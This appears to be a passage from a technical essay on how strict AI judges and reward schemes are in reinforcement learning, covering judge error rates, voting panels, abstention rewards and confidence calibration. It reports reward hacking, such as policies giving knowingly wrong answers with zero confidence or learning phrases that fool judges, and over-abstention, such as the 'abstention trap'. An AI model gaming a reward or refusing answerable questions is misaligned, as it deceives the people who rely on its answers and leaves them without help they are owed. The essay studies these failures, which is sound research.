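Language models can be better than human judges at following a legal rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 U.S. federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, though sympathy was legally irrelevant. It influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed the precedent, much as law students had done.

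That is encouraging for written instructions, but reading a precedent is different from estimating how likely a claim is to be true. A model could understand that it should accept only claims that are at least 90% likely, and still apply a much lower standard because it overestimates their probability.

### Which mistakes AI judges make

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of judges used in reinforcement learning. The simplest judges extract a final answer and compare it with an answer key by fixed rules. They mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because a rule that expects "1/2" may not recognise "0.5". On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers can be phrased in more ways, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

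Even small details of the software affect which answers a checker accepts. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers, all exactly equivalent to the answer key. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

Language models acting as judges, by contrast, tend to be too lenient. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

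Both tendencies have exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Programs that run code against a set of tests are rule-based, but they tend to accept bad code because the tests don't cover every case. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what a judge checks and who built it matter more than its type.

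A single pair of error rates can also hide large differences between questions. One judge without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In effect, it applied a far stricter standard to hard questions under the same instructions. The same judge caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible. Designers who test a judge on an early version of the model being trained may therefore badly overestimate how well it will do on a later version.

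### What an accepted claim is worth

The standard of proof that a judge meets depends on both its error rates and the share of the claims it sees that are true.

Take the model judge from MATH-500, and suppose it sees 1,000 claims of which 20% are true. It accepts 83.8% of the 200 true claims, which is about 168, and 33.6% of the 800 false ones, which is about 269. The probability that an accepted claim is true is therefore

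168 / (168 + 269) = 38%.

The judge may be instructed to accept only correct answers, but only 38% of the claims it accepts are true, which falls short of even the preponderance standard. Since 38% is an average, some of those claims must be even less likely to be true.

The table repeats the calculation for AceMath-7B-RM and for other shares of true claims. The two judges' results come from different tests, and the wrong responses in AceMath's test were made by artificially corrupting right ones, so the comparison is rough.

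| | Model judge on MATH-500 | AceMath-7B-RM |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 33.6% | 2.0% |
| True claims rejected | 16.2% | 39.2% |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Accepted claim is true, if 20% of claims are | 38% | 88% |
| Accepted claim is true, if 50% of claims are | 71% | 97% |
| Accepted claim is true, if 90% of claims are | 96% | over 99% |

The two values of J are fairly close, so a policy that always answers would gain about as much from being right under either judge. But acceptance by one judge is much stronger evidence that a claim is true than acceptance by the other. Acceptance by the MATH-500 judge multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 2.5 (83.8% divided by 33.6%), while acceptance by AceMath multiplies them by about 30. For an accepted claim to be 90% likely to be true, it must have been 78% likely before judging with the MATH-500 judge, and about 23% likely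 with AceMath.

These rates come from ordinary answers. They don't apply once a policy has learned phrases that trick the judge.

### Moving the threshold of a single model

A judge that accepts too much can be made stricter if it produces a score as well as a verdict. One method is to ask the model whether a claim meets a requirement and, instead of letting it write an answer, to read off the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the margin as

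Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

They accept when the margin is above zero, that is, when "Yes" is more probable than "No". If those probabilities were accurate, a threshold of t would correspond to a margin of log[t/(1 − t)], which is 0 for a 50% standard, about 2.2 for 90% and about 4.6 for 99%.

Designers usually can't trust the probabilities that far, so they need a set of claims whose truth they already know. They can sort these by margin and set the cutoff at the point above which nine in ten are true. The right cutoff also depends on the mix of claims. If half the claims in the designers' set are true but only 20% of the policy's are, the starting odds are a quarter as high, and the margin has to rise by log 4, or about 1.4, to keep the same standard. A designer who follows the incentive rule, which ignores the policy's record, would not change the cutoff.

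A stricter cutoff helps only if the judge tends to score true claims higher than false ones. Xie and colleagues tested this kind of ability in small open models from the Qwen3 family, which had to say whether an answer met a written criterion. They compared three ways of measuring the model's judgment: its written verdict, the margin between yes and no, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that learns to predict the verdict from the numbers inside the model as it reads.

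On science questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 with written verdicts, 0.449 with the margin and 0.835 with the probe. These are macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to the criteria that answers met and those they failed. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.609, 0.756 and 0.864. The small model evidently held information that its choice between "Yes" and "No" did not reveal.

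The margin may have scored poorly partly because Xie and colleagues left its threshold at zero, whereas they chose the probe's threshold using a separate set of labelled examples. They also used GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct answers, and these agreed with a human check about 91% of the time. A high score therefore means that a small judge's verdicts closely match GPT-4o's, and the small judge may share GPT-4o's leniency.

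### Asking several judges

Using several judges and requiring more of them to agree also raises the threshold. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems. Each judge saw a correct solution alongside the attempt. The study treated human experts' grades as correct, and those experts had passed about a third of the attempts.

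| Rule | Good proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Share of passes that are good | Agreement with experts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three judges | 91.2% | 16% | 74.4% | 86.3% | 0.75 |
| All three judges | 77.7% | 7% | 85.5% | 87.9% | 0.71 |

The figures for bad proofs and for J follow from Grayzel's other results. Requiring unanimity cuts the number of bad proofs passed from about 107 to 45, but it also rejects 46 more good ones. Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity only while analysing the data, so he checked it on 600 proofs he had not used in that analysis. Unanimity again raised the share of passed proofs that were good, from 77.6% to 86.1%. He had also predicted that unanimity would agree with the experts more often than any other rule, but it only tied.

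Which rule is better depends on the purpose. The two rules disagree on the roughly 108 proofs that got exactly two votes out of three, 43% of which were good. Since that is below half, rejecting them slightly reduces the total number of mistakes. But only 34% of all the proofs were good, so a proof with two votes is more likely than average to be good, and under the incentive rule the judge should accept it. The difference in J is small enough that it could be due to chance.

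The unanimous panel meets a standard of about 85% only for this mixture of proofs. If 10% of the proofs had been good instead of 34%, with the same error rates, 56% of its unanimous passes would have been good.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A mistake in a proof that fools one judge is likely to fool the others, so panels are far less powerful than they would be if their members made independent mistakes. Grayzel's three judges individually passed roughly 10%, 18% and 28% of the bad proofs. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed about 0.5% of the bad proofs, or about three out of 659. They all passed 45. The judges may share errors because they learned from similar text or because some wrong proofs look right.

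Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, were worth only about two effective votes. In other words, combining nine of them removed about as much error as combining two independent judges would. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r between their errors, a standard formula for the effective number of votes among n judges is

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r].

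Nine judges with two effective votes would have a correlation of about 0.44. As the number of judges grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would count as fewer than 2.3 independent votes. Adding a judge that works differently, such as a program that runs the code or opens the citation, will probably help more than adding another language model.

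### Counting checks instead of votes

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) assesses the claims in scientific papers by giving each judge different evidence. Separate agents search the literature, work through the derivations, inspect the code and examine the design of the experiments, and another can run the code. Each applicable check reports whether it found enough evidence to support the claim, and a gate sets how many checks must find enough.

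- The lenient gate requires at least one.
- The moderate gate requires two thirds, rounded up.
- The strict gate requires all of them.

A claim that doesn't pass is marked unverified, unless the system found a specific problem with it. A claim with an unresolved contradiction fails every gate, however many checks support it.

On claims from 300 papers, the lenient gate accepted 84.7% of those that human annotators considered supported and 10.4% of those they considered flawed or doubtful. The moderate gate accepted 77.6% and 6.8%, and the strict gate accepted still less of each group. Moving from lenient to moderate rejects another 7.1% of the supported claims and 3.6% of the flawed or doubtful ones, so a supported claim is about twice as likely to pass the lenient gate but fail the moderate one. If the two groups were equally common, a claim with that result would have a 66% chance of being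 supported, and the moderate gate would be worth using only if the standard of proof were higher than 66%.

The gates also differ less when few checks apply to a claim. With one applicable check, all three gates require the same thing, and with two, the moderate and strict gates are identical. Designers who want a strict standard for some kind of claim must first give the judge several ways to check it.

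Better evidence reduced the acceptance of faulty claims more than a stricter gate did. When the same underlying model judged the claims in a single step, without these checks, it accepted 76.8% of sound claims and 29.6% of faulty ones. The moderate gate accepted almost the same share of sound claims but only 6.8% of faulty ones. Removing just the check on experimental design raised that 6.8% to 12.7%, which is higher than the lenient gate's rate with every check in place.

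Yue and colleagues also tested whether a model applies a written standard. Normally, a language model decides what each piece of evidence shows, and an ordinary program then applies the fixed rules. In this test, a language model received the complete rules, the same evidence and the same assessments of whether that evidence was sufficient, and assigned the verdicts itself. It accepted 12.4% of faulty claims, up from 6.8% with the program, and 80.9% of sound ones, up from 77.6%. The model had lowered the standard, much as mock jurors did not reliably follow the legal definitions they read. This is easy to fix, because a few lines of code can count checks and compare the total with a threshold.

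### Claims that judges can barely assess

These methods all assume that the judge can tell good claims from bad ones to some extent, which may not be true for research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The test contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

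Models chose the same proposal as the researcher between about 41% and 60% of the time, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring highest. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the researcher's choices 77% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

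Raising the threshold can't help a judge whose scores have nothing to do with quality. Suppose a share p of proposals are good, and the judge accepts those with a score above some cut. If the cut lets through a share s of the good proposals, it also lets through the same share s of the bad ones. The probability that an accepted proposal is good is then

(p × s) / [p × s + (1 − p) × s] = p,

whatever the cut. If 20% of proposals are good, 20% of the accepted ones will be good under a lenient standard, and 20% under a strict one. J is zero at every threshold, and a stricter judge simply accepts fewer proposals.

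A judge that is right 60% of the time does slightly better. Its choice multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%. If their errors were independent, six such judges would have to agree to raise it past 90%, and all six would choose the better proposal less than 5% of the time. If their errors were correlated, the judges probably couldn't meet the standard.

The order of the proposals also affected the verdicts. Swapping them changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, enough to move a proposal from 45% to 70%, past a 60% threshold. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter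 of the other 18. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Designers can correct a bias like this once they know about it, but changing the threshold would not have corrected it.

The researchers were not much better before the filtering. Judging alone at first, they agreed with colleagues who had scored the same proposals only 53% of the time. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, those who were strongly confident agreed with other researchers 68% of the time, but they accounted for only 65 of 353 comparisons. A higher standard helped here, because confidence after a discussion was somewhat related to being right. The 77% estimate also applies only to cases that had passed this kind of filter, so it doesn't show how well people would judge unfiltered proposals.

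TASTE may understate how well both researchers and models can judge proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had reasoned only briefly and had no web search. Fable 5's accuracy did rise from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but more reasoning did not consistently help the other models. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

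When the proposed experiments are practical to run, a designer can use results from some of them to set the judge's threshold, but no such results are available for a plan that would take years to test.

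## Training on questions with known answers

Trivia and mathematics questions come with answer keys, so a judge only has to check whether the policy's answer matches the key, and its verdicts can be nearly free of error. Experimenters can then vary the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and measure what the policy learns to assert. The payoff formula derived earlier gives the assertion threshold for each set of points.

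### Binary and ternary rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Every version of the reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and took away 1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also took away 1 for "I don't know", which implies an assertion threshold of zero. The ternary reward gave 0 for abstaining, which implies a threshold of 50%. The paper also tested rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG when it could read retrieved documents.

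| Points for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 (ternary) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The binary reward gives an abstention the same score as an error. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. The binary reward scores both −1, so the update favours neither, while the ternary reward scores the abstention above the group's average. Training with the binary reward therefore never reinforces abstaining, and it discourages abstaining whenever another attempt in the group is correct.

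The binary reward produced more correct answers than the ternary reward, but also many more wrong ones. Llama answered about 24 more questions per hundred under the binary reward, and only about 4 of those extra answers were correct. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the binary-trained model was wrong nearly every time, while the ternary-trained model abstained on 84.5% of them. Qwen showed a similar pattern. Averaged over four sets of questions, it answered 47.9% correctly and 50.1% wrongly under the binary reward, and 37.6% correctly and 14.6% wrongly under the ternary reward.

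Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best score for an abstention. But their main measure of truthfulness subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as 0, so it uses the same 50% threshold. If the measure instead gives half a point for abstaining, the model trained with that half point scores slightly higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best score for an abstention depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

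The figures also allow a rough check on whether the policy follows the thresholds. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed about 10 answers per hundred questions, and 63% of those had been correct. This is as expected, since a 50% threshold should keep such answers and a 75% threshold should drop them. But raising it from 25% to 50% removed answers that were correct only 13% of the time, which a policy that followed the 25% threshold would not have given.

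### The abstention trap

A ternary reward can also teach a policy to stop answering almost entirely. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, this time without documents. Early in training the models were often wrong, and many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups the abstentions scored above average, so the update made abstaining more likely.

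At that stage, abstaining is often the better choice under a 50% threshold. But a policy that stops answering no longer produces the occasional correct answer that training could reinforce. Once every attempt in every group abstains, training has no signal to reverse the behavior. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the ternary reward quickly drove Llama to abstain on every question.

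Their remedy scores abstentions according to whether any attempt in the group is correct. If at least one is, they treat the question as one the policy can answer, and abstentions lose a point just as errors do. If none is, abstentions earn a point and errors still lose one.

They also divide training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On those questions, groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect, so they can't push the policy toward abstaining on everything. The other half use the group-dependent reward, which preserves some abstention. In the second stage, every question uses the group-dependent reward.

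| Results on Natural Questions | Llama: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Binary (threshold 0%) | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0.0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0.0% |
| Ternary (threshold 50%) | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

KARL has no fixed assertion threshold, but it is possible to estimate one. Take a group of eight in which the other seven attempts all answer, each with probability p of being correct. Abstaining earns a point only if all seven fail, which has probability (1 − p)^7, and otherwise loses one. Answering earns a point with probability p and otherwise loses one. Answering is therefore better when

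p > (1 − p)^7,

which is true above about 20%. The threshold rises if some of the other attempts abstain. Part of KARL's gain in correct answers over the ternary reward therefore probably comes from a lower standard, and not only from escaping the trap.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the model. KARL led Llama to answer 13 more questions per hundred than the ternary reward did, and 60% of those extra answers were correct. It led Qwen to answer about 34 more per hundred, of which 43% were correct. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, KARL is the better choice for Llama and the worse one for Qwen. Gao and colleagues rank it first for both, on a score that also penalises heavy abstention. If a wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a correct one gained, a policy that never answered would beat all the models in the table.

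The case for KARL is stronger on other subjects. Llama answered 55.8% of a set of biomedical questions correctly before training. That share fell to 39.0% after ternary training on Natural Questions but rose to 57.7% with KARL. A model trained to abstain on trivia may thus also abstain on medical questions it could answer correctly.

Gao and colleagues also tried using only the binary reward in the first stage. The policy stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not restore abstention because training can strengthen only behavior the policy sometimes shows.

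### One reward, two models

The same scoring rule can affect models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the researchers varied the score for abstaining.

| Points for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
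|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

Each question had four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. At a 25% threshold, guessing scores as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite answered just under half of the questions correctly before training. A model with that accuracy that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should abstain on every question once the threshold passes 50%, and Granite abstained on every question at 65%. Qwen was evidently much better at distinguishing them, since 82% of the answers it still gave at that threshold were correct. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little,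 but the increase in Granite's abstention is too large to be chance.

On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite abstained too rarely. It abstained on only 0.03% of them before training and never did so after training with an abstention score of −0.25, though its correct answers rose to 66%. In a later attempt, Jha and colleagues first showed the model examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After further training with a score of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems but answered only 35% correctly. A designer therefore has to check how often a model abstains before training, as well as choose the scores.

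### Choosing which answers to show

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* For a threshold t, a correct answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. They trained the policy at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested it at 65% and 85%.

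The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of trainable parameters. It learned to estimate the probability that an answer was correct by training on 8,000 of the original model's answers. The system showed an answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. A simpler filter used the original model's own estimate, corrected using a separate set of questions. The table gives the results on 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over the two test thresholds. The shares of correct and wrong answers follow from the paper's other figures.

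| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% | −0.141 |
| Best version of policy training | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 0.009 |
| Filter using the model's own estimate | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 0.024 |
| Learned selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% | 0.042 |

The selector released many more correct answers than the filter and about as many wrong ones. Policy training improved greatly on the original model, but results varied too much between repeated runs for Terven and colleagues to establish which version of it was best. Their runs used only 504 questions, compared with 19,200 for KARL, so this is weak evidence against policy training in general.

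On a different set of questions, the open version of Natural Questions, the selector still outscored the filter, but both scored worse than never answering. The selector's average score was −0.012, and 43% of the answers it released were wrong according to the answer key. A selector doesn't have the answer key when it decides, so it faces the same difficulty as a judge with incomplete evidence. The policy behind it still guesses, and anyone who uses the policy without the selector will see those guesses.

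### Telling a model the threshold

If designers could state the threshold in the prompt, they would not need separate policies for film dates and drug doses. Existing models respond to such instructions unevenly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt stated a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, those penalties imply confidence thresholds from 9% to 99%. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their rate of abstention changed significantly with the penalty. At high penalties, the models would have scored much better by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was below the threshold.

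Models do better when the prompt states the threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told four models to answer a multiple-choice question only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage. They had first measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the options when it could not abstain. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher and when their confidence was lower.

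Kumaran and colleagues calculated how many points of threshold one point of confidence offsets, to see how the models combined the two. A model that compared them directly would have a value of 1, and DeepSeek came close at 1.05. Google's Gemma 3 27B underweighted its confidence, with a value of 0.66, so a 30-point rise in confidence would offset a rise of only about 20 points in the threshold. Qwen 80B and GPT-4o overweighted theirs, at 1.49 and 1.80.

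GPT-4o also leaned strongly towards abstaining. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the instruction told it to answer. One possible reason is that the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for help, which sounds more attractive than admitting ignorance.

As with jury instructions, the wording of the prompt mattered. Under the original prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's value of 0.66 therefore describes its behaviour under a favourable prompt.

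A model may also fail to act on useful information it has about its limits. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten models leaned towards answering versus abstaining just before they wrote a response. The balance between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but it still favoured answering in an average of 27% of unanswerable cases.

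### Training a model to follow the threshold

Training can improve this, but the first attempt failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a randomly chosen threshold into each prompt and set the penalty to match. The policy's refusals barely changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even when the threshold was zero.

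*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure mainly to a step in the original GRPO algorithm that divides the scores by their spread. In a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, a 1-point penalty gives an average of −0.75, so the abstentions are 0.75 above the average and the errors 0.25 below. With a 9-point penalty, those distances and the spread are all nine times as large. After the division, the abstentions come out at +1.73 and the errors at −0.58 in both cases, so the update is the same whether the prompt required 50% or 90% confidence.

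The same cancellation happens in any group with only two different scores. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer. Wei and colleagues also used this division, so the differences they found between abstention scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 must have come from those mixed groups or from chance. Their binary scoring is an exception because it gives abstentions the same −1 as errors. A threshold calculated from the points therefore shows what the designer intended, but the algorithm may enforce a different one.

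He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all three scores at those thresholds by the same factor, which leaves the assertion threshold unchanged. They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with thresholds of up to 90%. When they raised the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% on average across eight tests, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

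The policy had learned to respond to the threshold, but it still missed the 90% target by nine points. Terven and colleagues also left out the division, but when they raised the threshold from 65% to 85%, the share of questions their policy answered fell by only about two points. That share fell by as much in a control whose reward ignored the threshold. Their much smaller training set is a likely reason, so removing the division is probably necessary but not enough.

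### Rewarding accurate confidence

Designers can train a policy without setting a threshold by asking it for an answer and a probability that the answer is right, and rewarding both. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence, c. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c².

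Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of being right about a film's release year.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

Under this rule, a policy with a 60% chance of being right scores best on average by stating 60% confidence. In general, a policy that has probability p of being right and states p earns p² on average, so it also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns nothing.

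Wu and colleagues show that the reward in the table equals the average score an answer would get across all thresholds t from 0 to 1. At each threshold, a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 2t − 1. The policy counts as answering if its stated confidence is at least t. The policy therefore learns for every threshold at once, and someone else can later choose a threshold of 50% for film dates and 90% or more for drug doses.

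Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general-knowledge questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. With a reward for correctness alone, the model answered 63.0% correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the combined reward, it answered 62.1% correctly and the gap fell to 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the combined reward and 46 with the reward for correctness alone. A gap of 21 points is still too large to support a 90% standard for doses.

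Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that small changes to the reward formula can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. Under a safe reward, a policy gets its best average score by stating its true confidence, and that score never falls as its chance of being right rises. Doubling the confidence penalty preserves the first condition but breaks the second, because an honest policy then earns 2p² − p on average, where p is its chance of being right. At 40% that is −0.08, while giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever p is between 0 and 50%.

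Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in practice. On general-knowledge questions, doubling the penalty cut a small Qwen model's accuracy from 21% to under 10% on hard questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. With Damani's version, accuracy stayed close to the original figures. When the reward depended only on how accurate the model's stated confidence was, its accuracy fell almost to zero, because it could be perfectly calibrated by answering wrongly every time and reporting no confidence in its answers. The doubled penalty did no visible damage on one set of mathematics problems, however, so a flawed reward can pass a test on one subject and fail on another.

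Some of the answers that Tan and colleagues count as gaming were "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is an honest abstention. The doubled penalty had in effect restored a 50% assertion threshold. An invented release year with zero confidence is worse, because a reader may see the year and overlook the confidence score.

### Doubt that an answer key removes

The acceptance threshold matters very little when there is an answer key. In these experiments the judge marked each answer correct or wrong, and never had to decide what to do with an unsupported claim like the one about when muscle pain starts. The results are therefore evidence about the assertion threshold, but they cannot show which default verdict is best. They also don't test whether a policy would invent citations to satisfy a strict judge, because answers received no reward for their sources.

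The questions also had short answers, so abstaining meant giving no answer. A model writing several paragraphs can drop one doubtful claim and keep the rest. Binary RAR is a reward designed mainly for these longer answers, and applying it to short ones implies that the model should answer only when it is certain.

A judge with an answer key can still be wrong. Terven and colleagues scored answers by whether they exactly matched the key after minor formatting changes. When they reviewed 150 responses by hand, with help from ChatGPT, they found that this check had rejected 40 correct answers. They had chosen the sample for variety, so this is not an estimate of the overall error rate. A policy rewarded for accurate confidence learns to state how likely the judge is to accept its answer. If the judge rejected a fifth of correct answers because of their wording, the best confidence to state for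 an answer that was certain to be correct would be 80%.

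## Training on long answers that the judge can only partly check

Answers of several paragraphs rarely come with an answer key, so the judge has to build one from whatever evidence it can find. Most systems do this in roughly the same way.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state a single fact.
2. A search retrieves passages that may bear on those claims.
3. A language model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported (unsettled either way).
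4. A formula combines the labels into a score.

VeriScore, a widely used version of the procedure, extracts only claims that evidence could in principle verify, then checks them against web search results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) points out that when the search finds no support for a true claim, this last step defaults to giving it the same label as a false one.

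### One answer under four rules

Suppose an answer about simvastatin makes ten claims. The evidence supports six, contradicts one and leaves three unsettled. The table gives the answer's score under four defaults, and what the score would have been if the policy had left some claims out.

| An unsupported claim... | Score | Without the three unsupported claims | Without the contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
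| counts as false | 60% | 86% | 67% |
| earns a quarter of a point | 68% | 86% | 75% |
| drops out of the calculation | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| counts as acceptable | 90% | 86% | 100% |

If unsupported claims count as false, deleting any one of them raises the score as much as deleting the contradicted claim. The policy therefore learns to drop both kinds equally, even if all three unsupported claims are true. If unsupported claims count as acceptable, adding them raises the score, and ten more claims that nobody can check would take the answer from 90% to 95% without correcting its error. Leaving unsupported claims out of the calculation removes both incentives, but it also gives the policy no reason to find a source or to stop inventing details.

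A quarter of a point looks like a compromise, but here it works much like the strict rule. If S of an answer's T claims earn a point, adding another claim with probability p of earning one raises the average score when

(S + p) / (T + 1) > S / T,

which simplifies to p > S/T. A new claim helps only if its expected credit exceeds the answer's current average, so a claim worth a quarter of a point lowers any answer that scores above 25%.

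When the reward is the share of supported claims, the same inequality sets the assertion threshold at the share the answer has already reached, which is 60% for a mediocre answer and 95% for a very good one, whatever the subject. Because p is the probability that the judge will find support, a judge that often misses support for true claims adds to the chilling effect described earlier.

### How much the default can matter

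Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from a random sample of 1,000 articles. Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 of them. It supported 68.4% of the claims in those articles, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The articles score 68.4% if unsettled claims count as false, about 76% if they get a quarter of a point each and about 99% if they count as acceptable. If unsettled claims are left out, the average article scores 97.1%. They report the three labels separately, so readers can see that most of the shortfall comes from missing evidence.

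They built the encyclopedia by following links outward from a single article. Wikipedia supported 84.6% of claims two links from the start, but only 56.0% six links out. It contradicted about 1% at both distances. The strict score fell because Wikipedia covers the more obscure subjects less fully, and a policy trained on that score could raise it by keeping to well-documented subjects. The lenient score has the opposite fault, since it accepts unsettled claims, some of which are presumably false.

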